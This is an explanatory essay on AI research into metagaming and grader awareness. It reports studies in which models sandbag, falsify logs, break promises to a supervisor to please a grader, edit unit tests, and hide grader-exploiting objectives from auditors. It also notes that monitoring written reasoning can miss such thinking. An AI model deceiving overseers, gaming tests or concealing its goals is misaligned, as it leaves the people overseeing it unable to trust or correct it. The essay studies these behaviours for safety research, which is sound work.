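In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) measured such reasoning during part of the reinforcement learning used to train o3, a large reasoning model. This part of training was aimed at improving the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. In a language model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story in the prompt. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if it is mistaken or the model doesn't conclude that it is in a test.

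Metagaming became more common over this training, in both alignment tests and tests of difficult engineering. Reasoning in which the model suspects that its alignment is being tested, a narrower category, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests but stayed at zero in the engineering tests. But when asked afterwards whether a conversation was real or a test, the model did not become significantly more accurate over the training.

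In a test called Log Falsification, metagaming increased steadily while the number of reasoning tokens stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. The model also started searching its environment for a grader that it assumed was there.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the model at the end of this training with the o3 that OpenAI released after safety training:

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
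|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task: does the model claim to have finished a task that can't be done? | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
| Log Falsification: does it alter records that exceed a limit? | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Sandbagging QA: does it answer badly on purpose, to avoid a penalty for scoring well? | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The table also shows that metagaming doesn't determine what the model does. Before safety training, 95.2% of the Log Falsification samples contained a misaligned action and only 54.9% contained detected metagaming, so at least 40% contained the action without detected metagaming. In the sandbagging test, at least 21% of samples contained metagaming without deliberate failure. In another test, where the model reports its answers on a survey to a safety board, it increasingly reasoned about reward and oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions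 ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya stress that metagaming can accompany good behavior as well as bad.

The large drop in Log Falsification could mean that safety training taught the model to act well for good reasons, or that it taught the model not to write down its metagaming. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish the two.

Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's recent internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates can't be compared because they come from different models, and one counts conversations while the other counts turns. Both cover only reasoning that the models wrote out.

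### Grader awareness in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic looks for this reasoning in models' internal activations as well as in their text. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's tests, has a section on unverbalized grader awareness in training transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on verbalized grader awareness.

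The most detailed figures in circulation are secondhand, from a summary of the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on a company blog, Digital Applied (2026). According to the blog, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where the risk of exploiting the grader was high. The awareness was actively exploitative in 6% of episodes, and the model almost never put it into words. The blog also reports that the rate of hidden awareness fell to about 3% in real deployment.

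If these figures are right, monitoring a model's written reasoning would miss most of its thinking about graders. The figures are much higher than OpenAI's rates for deployed models, but the two companies used different methods on different models, and the 24% comes from tasks where such thinking was especially likely.

According to the same summary, awareness of being graded made the model hedge more and remark more on its own transparency, but didn't affect the code itself. Such changes might please a reader without improving the result. They could come from a prediction about the reader or from a habit that accompanies grader awareness, and an activation that encodes "I am being graded" doesn't show which.

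Being aware of a grader is also different from suspecting a test. A model can do either without the other. For example, it can consider what would score well in a conversation it believes is real. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 said it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier models did.

### Ordinary competence or gaming

Skeptics reply that working out what a task requires is part of doing it. A programmer with a vague request may ask what the tests will check, because the tests show what the request meant. In support of this reading, OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking in o3's training environments while metagaming increased. This reasoning about the grader may therefore have earned reward mostly by helping the model do what the tasks required.

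Critics also find the definition of metagaming vague. Two people could send a model the same coding task, but only the first might consider the tests part of it. The same reasoning about tests would then count as metagaming only in the second person's case, although the model sees identical text in both.

A clearer question is whether the model is considering what the person wants or what the person will notice. In the railway example, thinking "they want a date and a source" is ordinary competence, while "they can't find this book" is a reason to invent one. Some of o3's reasoning is about what people will notice. In a test that told it not to run code, it considered whether anyone would be able to see if it did, and leaned toward obeying because they would. In the survey test, it reasoned that it could lie because the board couldn't check its answers, then raised the concern that a hidden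 evaluation might compare them.

Even this kind of reasoning may not cause the action that follows it, because a model can write a plausible justification for something it would have done anyway. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell from the reasoning why the model took misaligned actions, and when they pushed its internal activations toward "evaluation" or "deployment", the effects on its behavior were mixed. However, they cite earlier work on the released o3 which found that its remarks about being tested changed how often it misbehaved, so written reasoning about oversight affects at least some decisions.

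Finding no reasoning about the rater in a model's written text is not reassuring either. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that monitors can't catch reasoning that never appears in the text. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

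Models may also rely on trained habits in some settings and pursue reward flexibly in others. MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026), a digest of AI safety work, describes an essay in which the blogger nostalgebraist distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from flexible pursuit of reward, which adapts to how strong the grader is. The blogger proposes that models use flexible pursuit only in situations that look graded. In tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extract hidden tests or source code, but it did not look for an answer key in ordinary software work. METR also reported in August 2026 that agents in another evaluation had gone to great lengths to understand how the scorer worked.

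These observations are mostly about automatic tests and monitors, whereas the argument about raters is about what people fail to notice in an answer. The survey test is the most relevant, but there the model considered whether a fictional board had the means to check, not which mistakes people tend to overlook. If nostalgebraist is right, a model might treat a chat with a human rater as ordinary conversation and so please the rater by habit, even though it reasons carefully about the grader of a coding test.

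## Experiments that change what a model believes its grader wants

The most direct test of whether a model uses what it knows about its grader is to give it a new belief about the grader and see whether its answers change before it gets any reward for changing them. If the model were answering out of habit, its answers would stay the same.

The simplest way to give a model a belief about its grader is to put it in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes asking a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

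But capable models can be suspicious of claims about what the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on these experiments, describes a model that decided the grader's stated preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. In another example, a model sided with the user because it thought graders would reward that, but its choice looked the same as that of a model that cared about the user.

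### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, therefore used synthetic document finetuning. They trained models on invented news articles, academic papers and company memos, all written as though some claim were true. A model trained this way tends to treat the claim as background knowledge.

Planting a single belief was not enough. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that required list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions to please them. Similarly, a model that learns that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake.

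The solution was to train two copies of the model on documents that describe two authorities with conflicting preferences. For the first copy, half the documents say that OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to comprehensions, and the other half say that users prefer for-loops, which are longer. For the second copy, the preferences are reversed. Each copy is trained on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens. The documents describe what the grader rewards and what users prefer, but never show a model complying, because the model being trained could simply imitate that.

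Højmark and colleagues call the difference between the two copies the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature such as comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the feature appears in the outputs of the copy that believes the grader $G$ wants it and the opposing authority $D$ doesn't. The second term is the same rate for the other copy.

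In an invented example, a model uses comprehensions 50% of the time. Reading thousands of documents that mention them adds 10 points, whoever is said to like them. Reading what the grader prefers moves the rate 25 points toward that preference, and reading what users prefer moves it 5 points toward theirs. The first copy reads that the grader likes comprehensions and users dislike them, so it uses them 50 + 10 + 25 − 5 = 80% of the time. The second reads the reverse and uses them 50 + 10 − 25 + 5 = 40% of the time. The grader gap is the difference between the two rates, 40 points.

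The 10 points come from salience, the effect of merely mentioning comprehensions in the documents. This effect raises the rate in both copies, so it cancels out in the subtraction. The subtraction leaves twice the difference between the grader's influence and the users'. A gap of zero could therefore mean that the model ignores both the grader and the users or that it follows both equally.

If the documents about the grader were more believable or easier to remember than those about users, that alone could still produce a gap. The researchers matched the documents for number, length, structure and tone, but they can't rule out every such difference. The problem is smaller when they compare two versions of a model trained on the same documents, because a fixed difference between the documents would affect both versions.

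The paper mostly reports gaps in log-odds, since a rate close to 0% or 100% can't move many points. A rise from 50% to 84% and a rise from 90% to 98% both multiply the odds by a little more than five, so each is a gap of about 1.7.

### Models with a known target

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. One learned to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the documents set the grader against users.

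The method worked less well with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers think the training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. This version had still moved toward users on all four sets, compared with the original. So the method seems more reliable for comparing related models than for determining which authority a single model favors.

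### The grader gap during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. The researchers tested three choices of coding style that have no right answer: comprehensions or loops, double or single quotation marks, and code that handles errors or stops when one occurs. They also set OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against the grader. As controls, they set the authorities other than the grader against one another. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Each set's average gap is based on about 1,800 outputs.

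Averaged over the 14 sets, the grader gap grew between the earliest checkpoint and the latest against all three opposing authorities. The researchers estimated the probability of an increase at 1.000, after rounding, in each case. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although the gap between users and EU law probably grew too, with a probability of 0.98.

The trend also varied by task. It was clear on the short Python tasks, but on a set of ordinary programming exercises the probability of an increase was only 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the opposing authority. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

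These probabilities account for the limited number of outputs but not for differences between training runs. The researchers trained each copy once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 points of one another, but any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents. The o3 checkpoints also all came from a single reinforcement learning run, so another run might show a different trend.

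Later checkpoints mentioned the planted beliefs more often in their reasoning, which could explain some of the increase. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only outputs whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each opposing authority. But on ten of the 14 sets, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's outputs, and sometimes none, so the check is weaker than that probability suggests.

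A better programmer might also associate coding style with graders more readily than with users or company leaders. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they haven't done so. But the gap grew on most tasks that involved a conflict such as whether to falsify a report, which makes a purely technical association less likely.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

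Preferring one style of quotation mark is harmless, so the researchers also taught the model beliefs about honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another copy learned the reverse.

In a test called Broken Promises, the model needs a certain tool to finish a coding task. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports how often it broke the promise:

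| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 outputs, so the sampling error is roughly 3 to 6 points either way. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when that meant keeping a promise it believed the leadership wanted it to break.

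The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before the researchers planted any beliefs, so learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed that checkpoint's behavior. It may already have assumed that graders reward finished work. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior a great deal. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because all of them discuss honesty and made it more salient.

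In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a clear example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that a grader running unit tests would fail an honest admission, made the promise and broke it. In a second test, Log Falsification, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and much larger at the late one.

This is the best evidence so far that training can unintentionally make a model's honesty depend on its beliefs about a grader. However, the documents described situations similar to the Broken Promises test, so the model didn't have to generalize far. The released o3 also went through safety training, so these checkpoints don't show how it behaves. The result doesn't meet Turner's test for a reward optimizer either, because a model that breaks its promise also finishes the task and doesn't have to choose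 between the task and the reward.

### Models that learned to cheat

The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b and a version of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood Research had trained both with rewards for passing unit tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, with comprehensions as the feature, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Each copy produced about 1,000 outputs.

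The planted documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than that one trick. The difference between the two models was consistent with Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more explicitly. But the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company.

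The comparison also doesn't show how much of the increase in the gap came from learning to cheat. The researchers compared each cheating model with its original version, not with a model that had received the same amount of reinforcement learning on tests it couldn't edit. o3's gap grew during a training run that wasn't meant to teach it to cheat, so reinforcement learning on code may raise the gap by itself.

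### Biases that a model had only read about

While the contrastive experiments planted beliefs about what a grader prefers, a 2025 Anthropic experiment planted beliefs about a grader's mistakes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 522,670 invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that found 52 biases in the reward models AI companies use. According to the documents, these reward models favor recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and mark down health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. The documents stressed that users don't share these preferences.

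The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. They first instructed a copy of the model to maximize the reward model's score, deleted the instruction and the copy's planning, and trained the model to imitate the resulting examples. Next they used reinforcement learning, with a simulated reward for each of these biases that a response exploited.

The model encountered the other five biases only in the documents. One was a liking for poems that end with some extra rhymes about the task of writing them. Another was a liking for legal discussions that end by urging the reader to call 911 about any crime they have witnessed. The researchers removed imitation examples in which any of the five could have applied, and the simulated reward ignored them. They measured how often the model exploited a bias when it had the chance:

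| Stage of training | 47 biases it was trained to exploit | 5 biases it had only read about |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The margins of error are 2 to 4 points. The original rates are above zero because, for example, some recipes contain chocolate anyway.

This is close to the museum test for the railway answer. The model had never earned a reward for exploiting the five biases, yet it came to exploit them more than twice as often as before. When the researchers skipped the documents and kept the rest of the training, the model exploited them much less. The increase therefore depended on what the model had read about reward models, and was not just a learned habit of adding odd details to its answers.

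A second test used biases that were not in the training documents. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor a new feature, such as unnecessary blocks of code. It then answered a question about a different article. After training, the model used the feature more often when told that reward models favored it than when told that another group did, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. Before training, there was almost no difference. The model had therefore become more responsive to reward models in particular, not just more suggestible.

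The table also seems to show that a model can know about a grader's errors without exploiting them. After the model read the documents, its average probability of answering questions about them correctly rose from 42% to 90%, but it exploited the biases hardly more than before. However, a marker in front of each document discouraged the model from bringing up the contents elsewhere. In a version without the marker, exploitation did increase after the documents alone. That increase could come from salience, since these documents had no second copy with opposite beliefs to cancel it out.

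Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal what it was doing. Afterwards, it talked about the biases in 3% of its responses to prompts designed to expose them, down from 39%. Four teams of researchers who didn't know about the training then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, after finding some of the invented documents in the training data. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A model that exploits what it knows about its grader may therefore be hard to catch by questioning it.

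### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, and published the resulting model. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, on pairs of responses in which one exploited more of the biases than the other. The model again began to exploit five biases it had only read about. Some of the original researchers took part, so the replication is not fully independent.

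The two experiments had different results for imitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku exploited the unreinforced biases more often after imitation alone, but Llama did not generalize to them until the researchers trained it on comparisons. The experiments used different models and differed in the details of training, so the cause is unclear. If the comparisons made the difference, that would be relevant to human feedback, which usually consists of comparisons too.

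Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for a shared mechanism inside the model and found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited several unrelated biases, such as quoting a country's population or recommending films nobody had asked about. The same feature was active when the model read the documents describing those biases, which suggests that the model connected its behavior with what it had read. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, so it isn't specific to the grader.

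### Automatic graders and human raters

In all these experiments, the graders were automatic, fictional or both. The documents about the Oxford study even say that researchers had ruled out biases in human raters as the cause. The model therefore learned to exploit reward-model artifacts, not human blind spots. The coding-style experiments didn't involve errors at all, because neither style is wrong. The honesty tests come closer to showing a model exploiting a rater's errors, since the model deceived a supervisor to get what it believed was a better score, but it thought the grader was a program running tests.

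Anthropic's model and its replication exploited biases because researchers had trained them to exploit similar ones. These experiments show that a model can turn a description of a grader's errors into new behavior, but they don't show that ordinary training would teach it to do so. Of the models in this section, only the o3 checkpoints became more sensitive to a grader without anyone intending it.

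None of these studies planted a belief about a real human blind spot, such as that raters don't look up page numbers, and then measured whether real raters approved more wrong answers. The results might not carry over to that case, because the preferences are explicit in the invented documents, whereas a model would usually have to infer what people overlook from scattered writing and feedback. A model has also already learned a great deal about people, and documents that contradict what it has learned might not change its beliefs.

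The contrastive experiments also used mostly coding tasks, whereas human raters mostly judge ordinary chat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggests that in ordinary chat a model may rely on learned habits rather than on its beliefs about what the grader wants.
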